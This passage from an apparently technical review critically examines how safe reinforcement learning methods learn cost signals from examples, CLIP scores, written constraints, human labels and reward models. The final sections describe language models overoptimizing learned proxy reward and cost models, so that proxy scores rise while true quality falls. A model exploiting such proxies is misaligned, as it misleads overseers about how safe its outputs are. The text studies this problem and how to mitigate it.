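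Incident records also conflict with the requirement that non-preferred trajectories do the task well, because a car that crashes usually doesn't reach its destination. When the researchers used examples with high cost and low reward on Point-Circle2 and Point-Goal1, none of the algorithms learned a safe policy. They explain that an agent can fail in many ways, such as standing still or circling, and a small set of examples can't cover them all. They left this case to future work, although they had suggested accidents as a possible source of examples.

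In one test in *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026), a person supplied the distinction. An operator used a joystick to drive a wheeled robot past two obstacles 114 times, including ten deliberately aggressive runs and ten conservative ones. The method imitates the aggressive runs but tries to stay within the range of behaviour seen in the conservative ones. The robot reached its goal in all ten trials and never came within the unsafe distance of an obstacle. This is closer to practice than sorting runs by a cost function, but the operator made the two groups differ on purpose, so they were probably much cleaner than incident records would be.

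### Comparing SafeMIL with a different algorithm

Burnwal and colleagues compare SafeMIL with COptiDICE, an offline algorithm that had access to the true rewards and costs. In the table, a return of 0 equals that of a random policy and a return of 1 equals that of COptiDICE. Each cost is the difference from COptiDICE's average cost.

| Task | Copying all unlabelled data: return | Copying all: cost difference | SafeMIL: return | SafeMIL: cost difference |
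|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.97 | 14.72 | 0.99 | 1.19 |
| Swimmer | 0.87 | 89.79 | 0.87 | 10.16 |
| Ant | 1.00 | 38.51 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Point-Circle2 | 1.08 | 83.38 | 0.94 | 39.18 |
| Point-Goal1 | 1.70 | 10.33 | 1.46 | 5.61 |
| Point-Button1 | 1.02 | −10.69 | 0.95 | −10.26 |

SafeMIL clearly reduced costs on the velocity tasks with little or no loss of return. SafeMIL also reports a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best competing imitation method, but this is a ratio of differences in cost from COptiDICE. On Walker2d, the difference is 1.19 for SafeMIL and 6.91 for the best competitor. If COptiDICE had a cost of 15, SafeMIL's cost would be 16.2 and the competitor's would be 21.9, about a third higher. The differences also don't show whether any policy met a particular cost budget.

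COptiDICE is a poor guide to how much knowing the true cost helps. On Point-Button1, an agent that copied all the behaviour it was shown, with no safety signal, had a lower average cost than COptiDICE and a slightly higher return. This contradicts the researchers' description of COptiDICE as the optimal achievable performance. SafeMIL and COptiDICE also differ in their algorithms and their access to rewards, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to the missing cost alone.

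Seo and colleagues show how much the choice of algorithm alone can matter. They estimated safety labels from ten safe trajectories and the unlabelled data, then gave those labels to three existing algorithms on 38 DSRL tasks. The average cost was within the limit on 4 tasks for FISOR-IL, 20 for the Constrained Decision Transformer and 29 for TraC.

### Running OSIL with the learned cost and with the true cost

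OSIL's main results have the same weakness, because their reference agent is the Constrained Decision Transformer, trained on true rewards and costs. But Burnwal and colleagues also ran two versions of OSIL on each task. One learned its cost from the non-preferred examples, and the other used the true cost. Both imitated the same recordings, used the same kind of critic and policy loss, and had no access to rewards, so a difference between them is much easier to attribute to the source of the cost.

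On the three velocity tasks, the two versions performed almost identically. On Point-Circle2, the version with the true cost did better. On Point-Goal1 and Point-Button1, policies trained on the learned cost had low cost but earned less reward than those trained on the true cost.

How the examples were selected may explain the lower reward. On both these tasks, the non-preferred trajectories had an average return about 13 per cent higher than the unlabelled ones, so a cost model could learn to treat progress towards goals as a sign of danger.

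A difference in scale could also be responsible. Doubling every cost makes OSIL's penalty stronger, and there is no budget to bring the two versions to the same level of caution. Suppose one policy has a reward of 15 and a cost of 10, and the other a reward of 20 and a cost of 20. The first might have a worse cost model, or it might be giving up more reward for safety. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could run both versions with several values of $\bar\alpha$ and compare their rewards at equal true cost.

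### Accuracy on the dataset and results under the new policy

Burnwal and colleagues also plotted the predicted total cost of each unlabelled trajectory against its true total. They write in the main text of the published paper that the model recovers the true cost function in most environments. The appendix reports recovery of the total cost on three of the six tasks and partial recovery on the other three. The table shows these results beside the comparison of policies.

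| Task | Total cost on the dataset | Policy with the learned cost, compared with the true cost |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Recovered | Nearly identical |
| Ant | Recovered | Nearly identical |
| Swimmer | Partly recovered | Nearly identical |
| Point-Circle2 | Recovered | Worse |
| Point-Goal1 | Partly recovered | Low cost, lower reward |
| Point-Button1 | Partly recovered | Low cost, lower reward |

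The cost model's accuracy on the dataset did not reliably predict how well the policy would do. On Swimmer, a partly accurate model was good enough, while on Point-Circle2 the model recovered the totals but the policy still did worse than with the true cost. The plots are also a lenient test, because the cost model was trained partly on the unlabelled trajectories. As with RCI, the model can get a total right while assigning the cost to the wrong steps.

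As with RCI, the new policy may behave in ways the dataset doesn't contain. Suppose every recorded robot either drove fast through a hazard or slowly around it. The true cost counts steps inside the hazard, but the model has learned to count fast steps.

| Route | In the dataset? | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, through the hazard | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Slow, around the hazard | Yes | 0 | 0 |
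| Slow, through the hazard | No | 20 | 0 |
| Fast, around the hazard | No | 0 | 15 |

The model makes no errors on the recorded routes. But a policy that drives slowly through the hazard has a learned cost of zero and a true cost twice that of the worst recorded route. OSIL's penalty does not discourage this behaviour, and copying the recordings only partly prevents it. A policy that copies actions separately in each state can combine the direction of one recorded robot with the speed of another. Burnwal and colleagues note that the policy can also depart from the recorded behaviour where the recordings cover too few of the relevant states.

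The same plot for episodes of the trained policy would be a more direct test. It takes little extra work in a simulator, and Li and colleagues did something similar when they compared the learned and true costs of their final policies. SafeMIL uses the learned cost only to identify which recordings to copy, so accuracy on the dataset matters more directly for it. Small copying errors can still lead its policy into unfamiliar states, where the learned cost does nothing to correct it.

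## Vision-language and text models as the source of the safety signal

SafeMIL and OSIL need recorded examples of bad behaviour. If a pretrained model could recognise danger from a description, a user could write "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" instead of collecting examples or labels. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tried this with CLIP, a 2021 model that measures how well an image matches a text. But their agents also trained on the simulator's cost, so the study tests whether CLIP's scores help a learner that already has the true cost, not whether they can replace it.

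### How CLIP's scores enter training

The agent acts on a list of numbers from the simulator and receives no images. CLIP receives a picture of the scene after every step or every fourth step and compares it with four descriptions of good driving and four of bad driving. The picture's average similarity to each group, rescaled to between 0 and 1, gives a positive score $r^{\text{vlm}}$ and a negative score $c^{\text{vlm}}$. CLIP's parameters stay fixed throughout.

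The positive score adds a bonus to the reward:

$$\tilde r_t=r_t+0.1\,\kappa_t\,r^{\text{vlm}}_t,\qquad \kappa_t=\big|2\sigma\big(s(m_t-m_0)\big)-1\big| .$$

The gate $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the margin $m$, which is the similarity to the good descriptions minus the similarity to the bad ones. To calibrate the gate, Tetteh and Fleming collect 500 pictures from an agent that acts at random. They set $m_0$ to the median margin and choose $s$ so that a margin one interquartile range from the median gives a gate of 0.5. With a median of 0.020 and an interquartile range of 0.006, $s$ is 183, and margins of 0.014 and 0.026 both give a gate of 0.5.

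This calibration uses no labels and no true cost, so any user could repeat it. But the gate also opens when the margin is unusually low. In a check on the racing task described below, 71 per cent of the pictures taken during collisions had margins below the median, and the gate tended to be higher during collisions. The agent may therefore have received a larger bonus while it was hitting something.

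The negative score affects only the cost weight in PPO-Lagrangian. Tetteh and Fleming add a small term to the difference between average true cost and budget that drives the weight:

$$(J_c-25)+0.01\,(\bar c^{\text{vlm}}-0.5).$$

On the racing task, the average negative score was 0.624, so the extra term was about 0.001. Across all runs that used the term, the median gap between cost and budget was 15.2. When the researchers recalculated the weight without the term, the weight changed by at most 0.0004. The descriptions of danger therefore had almost no influence through this term. Even a perfect danger score could not have given advance warning this way, because averaging over thousands of steps discards the order of events.

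The true cost remained the constraint throughout training, and CLIP mainly contributed the bonus. For the final scores, the researchers removed the bonus and used only the simulator's reward and cost. The calibrated agents had a return of 31.8 in the training logs, with the bonus included, but only 0.06 without it. The evaluation can show whether the bonus changed how the agents drive, but not how they would drive if CLIP were the only source of safety information.

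### Racing results from two to five runs

The racing task is the hardest FormulaOne level in Safety-Gymnasium. A car has 1,000 steps to follow a walled track with 200 barriers and seven stages. The table gives averages over 50 episodes per run.

| Agent | Runs | Return | True cost | Runs within the budget of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP bonus, calibrated gate | 5 | 0.06 | 22.06 | 3 |
| CLIP bonus, original gate | 3 | 0.09 | 36.77 | 1 |
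| CLIP bonus, no gate | 3 | 0.25 | 39.63 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, matched settings | 2 | 0.06 | 10.73 | 2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, other settings | 3 | 0.19 | 108.57 | 0 |

The calibrated method's average cost is within the budget, but two of its five policies exceed it, so someone who trains a single agent may get one that is over budget. Three successes in five are also weak evidence about the method's reliability. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 15 to 95 per cent, and even two successes in two are compatible with a rate of 16 per cent. If costs vary roughly normally between runs, the 95 per cent interval for the average cost is about 7 to 37, so the method's long-run average could well be over the budget.

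Fixing the random seeds did not remove this variation. Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of five calibrated agents with the same seeds and settings. For one seed, the average cost over the last ten rounds of training was 32.6 in the first set and 12.1 in the second.

The measured cost of a trained policy also depends on which episodes are used to test it. The next table compares results on the first 20 of the 50 episodes used above with results on a separate set of 50, apparently for the same five policies.

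| Training seed | First 20 episodes | 50 other episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 26.95 | 11.10 |
| 123 | 53.30 | 13.82 |
| 456 | 26.25 | 25.70 |
| 789 | 9.90 | 10.66 |
| 1024 | 8.30 | 17.26 |
| Average | 24.94 | 15.71 |
| Policies within budget | 2 | 4 |

Two, three or four of the five policies are within budget, depending on which episodes are used to test them. A few episodes with very high costs probably account for much of the difference. In the main evaluation, 16 of the 250 episodes had a cost above 100, and they produced at least 29 per cent of the total cost. A single episode with a cost of 500 adds 25 to an average over 20 episodes, but 10 to an average over 50. Testing on more episodes reduces this kind of error, but it can't show how a sixth training run would turn out.

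The researchers also evaluated three policies from another method twice. This method replaced CLIP's danger score with a measure of novelty and had no bonus. The average cost was 35.99 the first time and 40.89 the second. Hardware may be one reason for such differences. In a follow-up, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) replayed stored racing episodes with the same policies. All five replays on the original type of hardware matched exactly, but none of the seven on other types did.

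The choice of baseline matters even more, because it decides whether CLIP appears to help or to harm. Both PPO-Lagrangian agents in the first table trained on the true cost, but they differed in their number of policy updates, starting cost weight and seeds. The calibrated method has twice the cost of one and a fifth of the cost of the other. An oracle baseline like these is also not an upper bound on performance.

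### Lower cost without anticipation

A car can keep its cost low by avoiding barriers or by hardly moving. In 1,000 racing episodes from six methods, no car completed a stage. Unconstrained PPO agents averaged 5.7 distance units and a cost of 342, while the calibrated CLIP agents averaged 2.3 units and a cost of 15.7. Distance does not fully explain the differences in cost, since four methods averaged between 1.9 and 2.3 units but had average costs from 15.7 to 38.9. Without the distances, though, a reader could easily mistake the low costs for careful driving.

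The clearest safety gain was in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with other traffic. The catastrophe rate is the share of episodes with a true cost above 100. On the hardest setting, the CLIP bonus reduced this rate from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent over ten runs per method, with a 95 per cent interval for the reduction of 3 to 22 percentage points. A second set of five runs with the same CLIP settings had a rate of 27.6 per cent, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers detected no change on the middle setting. On the easiest setting, the rate rose from 14.0 to 32.7 per cent with the bonus, over three runs.

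To test whether CLIP scores predict collisions, Tetteh and Fleming returned to the racing task and took 180 episodes from the calibrated agents and 180 from PPO-Lagrangian agents without the bonus. For every step without contact, they recorded whether a collision followed within 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps (40 steps is 1.6 seconds). They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen step before a collision had a higher CLIP score than a randomly chosen other step. An uninformative score would give 0.5, and they had set 0.60 as the minimum for evidence of prediction.

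The researchers tested the gate, the margin and both scores across all versions of the test, which gave 96 results between 0.149 and 0.497. Even the danger score tended to be lower before a collision, and counting the steps since the start of the episode predicted collisions better. They concluded that safety had improved without evidence of anticipation, but they measured the improvement in MetaDrive and ran the test on the racing task.

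The follow-up closed part of this gap. In 600 MetaDrive episodes with 416 separate collisions, Tetteh and Fleming detected no change in the gate at any of 51 time points around a collision. They also retrained agents on the hardest MetaDrive setting with a constant gate of 0.85. The catastrophe rate was 28.1 per cent without CLIP, 19.2 per cent with the real gate and 17.6 per cent with the constant one. The reduction with the constant gate was statistically significant (p = 0.036), though smaller than the experiment could reliably detect. They detected no difference between the two gates, but this does not prove that the gates are equally good.

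The safety gain therefore doesn't require a gate that responds to the current picture. As the experiment is described, only the gate was fixed, so the positive score may still have varied from picture to picture. A nearly constant bonus could also make agents passive. With typical values, the bonus is about 0.05 per step whatever the car does, and if reaching the destination ends the episode, an agent collects more of it by not arriving. This is a conjecture, but it fits one result from the first study's hardest setting, where 28.6 per cent of the CLIP agents' episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian.

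### What CLIP responded to

The follow-up also used a more sensitive test on the racing task, comparing the moments before each collision with collision-free moments in the same episode. The gate fell for about 20 steps before contact, so CLIP did respond to something, but probably not to the barriers. The fall was 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest barrier was far away and only 0.34 when it was close, although the researchers did not test this difference.

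Tetteh and Fleming reached a similar conclusion when they changed the descriptions. Before a collision, similarity to the four good descriptions fell by 0.53 standard deviations. When they rewrote the descriptions to state the opposite, for example that the car was not driving safely, similarity fell by 0.51. With descriptions of unrelated scenes, such as a bowl of fruit, it rose. They concluded that CLIP was mainly measuring how much the picture resembled a racing car on a track. A car that has drifted off course gives a less typical view and may soon hit something.

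With a larger version of CLIP, the danger score did rise before collisions. The researchers did not repeat the distance and wording tests on that version, so it may detect more than the smaller one.

An agent that brakes for a barrier, one that rarely moves and one that collects a constant bonus can all have the same total true cost. Telling them apart required measurements of distance and timing, and a control that removed the visual information from the gate.

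### Costs derived from written constraints

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, had already tried to replace the simulator's cost with one derived from text. Their constraints include "Do not cross lava more than five times" and bans on sequences, such as touching lava after stepping in water. The method has three stages:

1. An agent acts at random, and a script uses templates to write constraints that its trajectories violate.
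2. One network encodes trajectories and another encodes text. They learn to give a trajectory and a constraint similar codes if the trajectory violates the constraint.
3. While a new agent trains, each step costs 1 if the codes are similar enough to indicate a violation. Otherwise, a further network assigns a smaller cost based on how much the step contributes to a possible violation.

The researchers compared agents trained on these predicted costs with agents trained on the true cost, which was 1 at the moment of violation and 0 before it. A violation ended the episode, so the average true cost is the share of episodes with a violation.

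| Task | Algorithm | Trained on predicted cost | Trained on true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | PPO-Lagrangian | 28% | 61% |
| Grid world | CPPO-PID | 28% | 40% |
| Grid world | FOCOPS | 48% | 58% |
| Robot navigation | PPO-Lagrangian | 19% | 26% |
| Robot navigation | CPPO-PID | 11% | 35% |
| Robot navigation | FOCOPS | 10% | 41% |

The predicted cost led to fewer violations in all six comparisons, with nearly equal reward in five and higher reward in the sixth. However, the agents trained on the true cost were weak baselines. On robot navigation, two of the three had more violations than unconstrained PPO (32 per cent). When Dong and colleagues removed the smaller costs, PPO-Lagrangian's violation rate in the grid world rose from 28 to 56 per cent, close to the 61 per cent for training on the true cost. Most of the advantage there came from an earlier signal rather than a better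 definition of danger, as with AutoCost.

The same model also gave usable costs in a new grid world without retraining, and agents trained on those costs had violation rates comparable to those of agents trained on the true cost. The simulator still supplied information during training, because the script used what happened in each trajectory to write a matching constraint. The paper says that the true cost function was switched off for agents trained on predicted costs, but it also describes early termination as part of the task. If their episodes still ended at violations, the endings gave these agents information about the true cost.

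The model identified violations with 98 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs of trajectories and constraints, although about one in five of its alarms was false. The held-out pairs came from the same templates as the training data, so the accuracy may not hold for constraints that people write in their own words. The training also teaches the model to match "do not touch lava" with trajectories that touch lava, which it can learn without using the word "not".

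## Human labellers and language models, where no true cost function exists

Labels from people may differ from the true cost in ways that a script's labels never do. To find out how much this matters, some researchers add errors to the script's labels, while others replace the script with people. Language models have no true cost function, because no program can compute exactly how harmful an answer is. Researchers therefore have to score the trained model with an estimate, sometimes the same one that guided its training.

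### Simulated labellers that make mistakes

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for learning rewards from comparisons. They considered a script that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward unrealistic, but testing every algorithm with real people would have been too slow. They therefore gave the script several human weaknesses. It prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

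$$P(1\succ 2)=\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\big(r^1_t-r^2_t\big)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $H$ is the number of steps in each clip and $r$ is the true reward. The constant $\beta$ sets how consistent the answers are, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight earlier steps get. If both are 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

| Labeller | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
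| Stoc | Picks at random, with the probabilities above and $\beta=1$ |
| Mistake | Gives the Oracle's answer, but reverses it 10 per cent of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives earlier steps less weight, with $\gamma=0.9$ |

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. PrefPPO is a version of the method by Christiano and colleagues. PEBBLE adds a period of exploration without reward, and relabels its stored experience whenever the reward model changes. Lee and colleagues scored the walking tasks by dividing the agent's average true return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, and the arm tasks by success rate.

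Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, which give wrong answers. Label smoothing, a common technique for training on unreliable labels, did not help. On the four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle, perhaps because Oracle has to name a winner even when the difference is trivial. Letting labellers say they can't tell may therefore be more useful than forcing them to choose. Lee and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately for each environment. If they used the true return for this, a user with only an unreliable labeller could not repeat the tuning.

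The benchmark concerns rewards, but the same weaknesses could affect safety labels. Suppose a robot is unsafe for the first 20 steps of one 50-step clip and only at the last step of another. With $\gamma=0.9$, the 20 early steps have a combined weight of 0.37 and the late step has a weight of 1. A labeller with this memory would call the first clip safer, although its true cost is 20 times as high.

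All six labellers still start from the true reward, and the errors of Mistake and Stoc are random. More labels can correct random errors, but not a mistake that all the labellers share. If three labellers each make independent mistakes 10 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases.

Imitating human vagueness can also depend on the true reward. *RIME* (2024), a later method for noisy preferences, uses the same kinds of scripted labeller. Its version of Equal calls a tie if the difference in reward between two clips is below $0.1\,(H/T)R_{\text{avg}}$, where $H$ is the length of a clip, $T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the current policy's average return. For clips of 50 steps, episodes of 1,000 steps and an average return of 800, the threshold is 4. As the policy improves, the threshold rises and the labeller needs a larger difference to prefer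 one clip. Calculating that threshold requires the true reward.

Neither RLSF nor PbCRL, which both learn costs from feedback, has been tested with noisy human feedback. Li and colleagues tested PbCRL by reversing some of the simulated comparisons. On the Goal task, its learned costs were closer to the true distribution than the standard preference model's at error rates up to 10 per cent, but slightly further from it at 30 per cent. In the blocked-road driving task, the two methods were about equally close at every error rate.

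### What changes when people give the labels

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected labels from crowdworkers covering 30 tasks and about 15 million steps of recorded behaviour, then filtered them in two rounds to remove unreliable ones. They report that agents trained on the labels performed competitively with agents trained on carefully designed rewards. This is encouraging evidence that human labels can work outside a laboratory, but the labels had been filtered for quality, and the tasks were about doing well rather than staying safe.

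Yuan and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment in which Kim and colleagues found high rates of disagreement between synthetic labels and a small set of expert ones. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that synthetic labels may be misleading. A disagreement rate can't establish which labels were better, and neither can scoring the trained agents on the true cost. If people prefer a robot to cross a hazard slowly, for example, an agent that learns this preference will have a higher true cost than one that hurries across, and this scoring would count the people's judgement as an error.

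One way to separate mistakes from different aims is to teach people a reward function and then ask for their preferences. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* did this with a delivery game on a grid, and found that people's choices depended less on the reward collected in a clip than on how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. This means that people judging safety look ahead to what could happen after the clip. Suppose one car ends a clip driving towards a wall and another ends it driving away, and neither has hit anything. A script that adds up costs would give them equal scores, but most people would judge the second car safer.

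Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the mismatch by influencing people to fit the model, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In three studies, they showed people the quantities that a preference model uses, trained people to follow a model, or reworded the question. All three interventions had significant effects. Anyone who collects labels can use the last two, but the first requires calculating the quantities from the reward function, so it doesn't help a user who doesn't have one.

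Rewording the question could matter a great deal for safety, because people asked which clip they like better may combine progress and danger in a single answer. Yuan and colleagues support a format in which people compare two clips separately on several attributes, such as speed and adherence to rules. A cost model could then learn only from the answers about safety. Language-model researchers divide their questions in a similar way.

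### People who block or stop the agent

People usually compare or label behaviour after it has happened, but with a real robot they would want to prevent the accident. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this kind of prevention on three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. A person watched the agent for about four hours and blocked any action that would lead to a catastrophe. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over the supervision.

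The researchers had defined the catastrophes themselves: moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own shields in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The standard was therefore a count of events under a known rule, much like a true cost, although a person supplied the labels. In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe without harming the agent's learning. In Road Runner, deaths fell from about 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not stop, because the agent found situations that the Blocker misjudged.

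This is stronger evidence about human feedback than any test with a script, since the person's attention and reaction time were part of the experiment. But it doesn't show what happens when people disagree about what counts as a catastrophe, because the researchers had settled that in advance. Saunders and colleagues also concluded that the method would need an infeasible amount of labour in harder environments. As a hypothetical example, if one action in 10,000 were catastrophic and the Blocker needed 1,000 examples, a person would have to watch about ten million actions, which would take about 278 hours at ten actions per second.

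Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023) studied a related signal in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent learns about dangerous states from stops that prevent any further action. The scripted stops that Gelo and colleagues used for RCI come exactly at the first unsafe step, but a person who wants to prevent harm has to predict it and stop the agent earlier.

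Such stops are hard to check. If a supervisor halts a car two seconds before a possible collision, nobody finds out whether the car would have braked in time. A nervous supervisor and a perceptive one can both produce a record with no accidents. In a simulator, researchers could save the state at each stop, let the agent continue from there and count the unnecessary stops. They could not do this with a real car, so an agent trained on the nervous supervisor's stops might be far too cautious without anyone being able to prove it.

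### Safe RLHF learns its cost from people

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the constrained problem to language models in *Safe RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also label each answer as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels train a cost model $c(x,y)$. PPO-Lagrangian then adjusts the language model to solve

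$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le 0,$$

with an additional penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Unlike the cost in a robot simulator, the cost model's output can be negative, so a budget of zero does not rule out violations. An answer that the cost model scores as safe has a negative cost, which can offset the cost of a harmful answer. If nine answers each have a cost of −3 and the tenth has a cost of 20, the average is −0.7 and the language model is within its budget. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, state the stricter problem in which every answer must have a cost of at most zero. They then adopt the average, as most of the field does, because the strict version is hard to solve with neural networks.

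With no true cost to evaluate the result against, Dai and colleagues used three substitutes. They trained separate "unified" reward and cost models on data from all three rounds of their experiment, asked GPT-4 to compare answers, and asked people to do the same. The human evaluators judged 53.08 per cent of answers from the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to be harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of those from Beaver-v3, the model after three rounds of training.

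GPT-4 and the human evaluators agreed on the direction of the changes but not on their size. Dai and colleagues report the changes in Elo points, where a larger lead means a higher chance of winning a comparison. Beaver-v3 gained 245 points in helpfulness and 268 in harmlessness by GPT-4's judgement, and 364 and 238 by human judgement. A lead of 245 points corresponds to winning about 80 per cent of comparisons, and 364 to about 89 per cent. The human results are the best evidence in the paper because the evaluators did not take part in the optimisation. However, these results still reflect a definition of harm that the researchers wrote, and nobody can rerun the evaluators on a new model as one can rerun a simulator.

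### Which cost model trained the policy and which one scored it

Later studies have mostly relied on cost models and language-model judges. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, which uses a cost model to choose between finished answers. Du and colleagues' method, PD-DPO, trains a language model directly on comparisons. Li and colleagues tested PbCRL on a language model too.

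| Experiment | What supplied the safety signal | What scored the result |
|---|---|---|
| PbCRL on Llama-3.2-1B | Cost model trained on the Safe RLHF data | One cost model for all methods, and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| LARA, test of the budget | Cost model trained on BeaverTails data | The same cost model |
| LARA, comparison of methods | Cost model trained on BeaverTails data | Beaver unified cost model, and GPT-4o-mini |
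| PD-DPO, fixed cost weight | Harmlessness comparisons | Beaver v1.0 cost model |
| PD-DPO, adjusted cost weight | Harmlessness comparisons and the Beaver unified cost model | Beaver v1.0 cost model |

Li and colleagues scored all the methods with the same reward and cost models. They don't say whether these models were also used to train one of the methods. If they were, the comparison would favour that method. The win rates below come from Gemini, which compared each method's answers with those of the original fine-tuned model.

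| Method | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% | 2.78 | −0.57 |
| RLSF | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.31 | 1.10 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | 4.05 | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | 4.22 | −3.03 |

PbCRL leads on all four measures, but its lead in cost is tiny. In Du and colleagues' model, people call an answer with cost $c$ unsafe with probability $\sigma(c)$. If the scores in the table follow that scale, people would call an answer with PbCRL's average cost unsafe 4.6 per cent of the time, against 4.9 per cent for Safe RLHF. The difference in Gemini's evaluation is larger. Without any measure of variation between runs, it is hard to know how much of either difference would reappear in a second experiment.

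The agent trained on reward alone already has an average cost below zero, so on this measure it meets the safety constraint without any safety training. The test therefore can't show which method is better at enforcing a limit when obeying it means giving up reward. It also leaves open whether PbCRL succeeded for the intended reason. In the robot tasks, Li and colleagues could show that the dead zone brought the learned costs closer to the true ones. They attribute the language-model result to the same effect, but here they had no true cost distribution to compare with. They reasonably call the experiment preliminary.

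### Choosing answers with a cost model and then trusting its score

LARA leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and LARA returns the one with the highest value of $r-\lambda c$, a procedure called Best-of-N. To find the weight $\lambda$, Chittepu and colleagues estimate the average cost on a small set of calibration prompts, then raise the weight if the estimate exceeds the budget $\tau$ and lower it if the estimate is below. In their theoretical model, a higher weight never raises the average cost, so a binary search finds the right value.

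They then plotted average reward and cost for a range of weights on a separate set of test prompts. Average cost exceeded the budget below the chosen weight, and reward fell unnecessarily above it. This pattern held for two models with about 3 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, which is good evidence that the search works. But the cost in the plot is the same $c$ used to select the answers, so the plot does not show that people would find those answers acceptable.

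Selecting answers with an imperfect cost model makes them look less harmful than they are. Suppose a model writes 16 equally harmful answers, and the cost model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The answer with the lowest learned cost will score 1.77 below average, but it is just as harmful as the others. If the answers' true costs also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, the selected answer's learned cost will be 2.50 below average and its true cost 1.25 below, so half of the apparent improvement is due to the cost model's error. Training a policy against a learned cost can have the same effect.

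### Gold reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a way to measure this kind of error in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they let a large reward model stand in for the truth. The experiment has four steps:

1. Train a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters on human comparisons.
2. Let the gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers, and keep a tenth of them for validation.
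3. Train smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. Optimise a language model against a proxy, and record both the proxy score and the gold score along the way.

The gold model plays the same role as the true cost in a robot simulator, and its labels are equivalent to a scripted labeller's. With more optimisation, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

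To measure how far optimisation had gone, Gao and colleagues used $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of answers has changed from the original model. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

for Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning respectively. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and on the method of optimisation. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$.

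For Best-of-N with $n$ answers, KL is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2.

| Answers per prompt | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

With these constants, choosing from a million answers is hardly better than choosing from 16, but the proxy score would be much higher, so someone who watched only the proxy would think the answers were steadily improving.

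Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score that optimisation could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were little better than chance. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL distance but not the gold score, so in these experiments it worked much like early stopping.

Later studies found the same problem in other setups. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reversed a quarter of the labels to make them more realistic. They trained several proxies and optimised a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest. This practically eliminated the decline for Best-of-N, and with a small KL penalty it also prevented the decline under PPO. However, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that the members of an ensemble often made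 the same errors, which optimisation could still exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

For safety, an ensemble would use the highest of several learned costs instead of the lowest of several rewards. This would protect against errors that the cost models don't share, but if they all learned from labellers who overlooked a danger, they would probably underestimate its cost.

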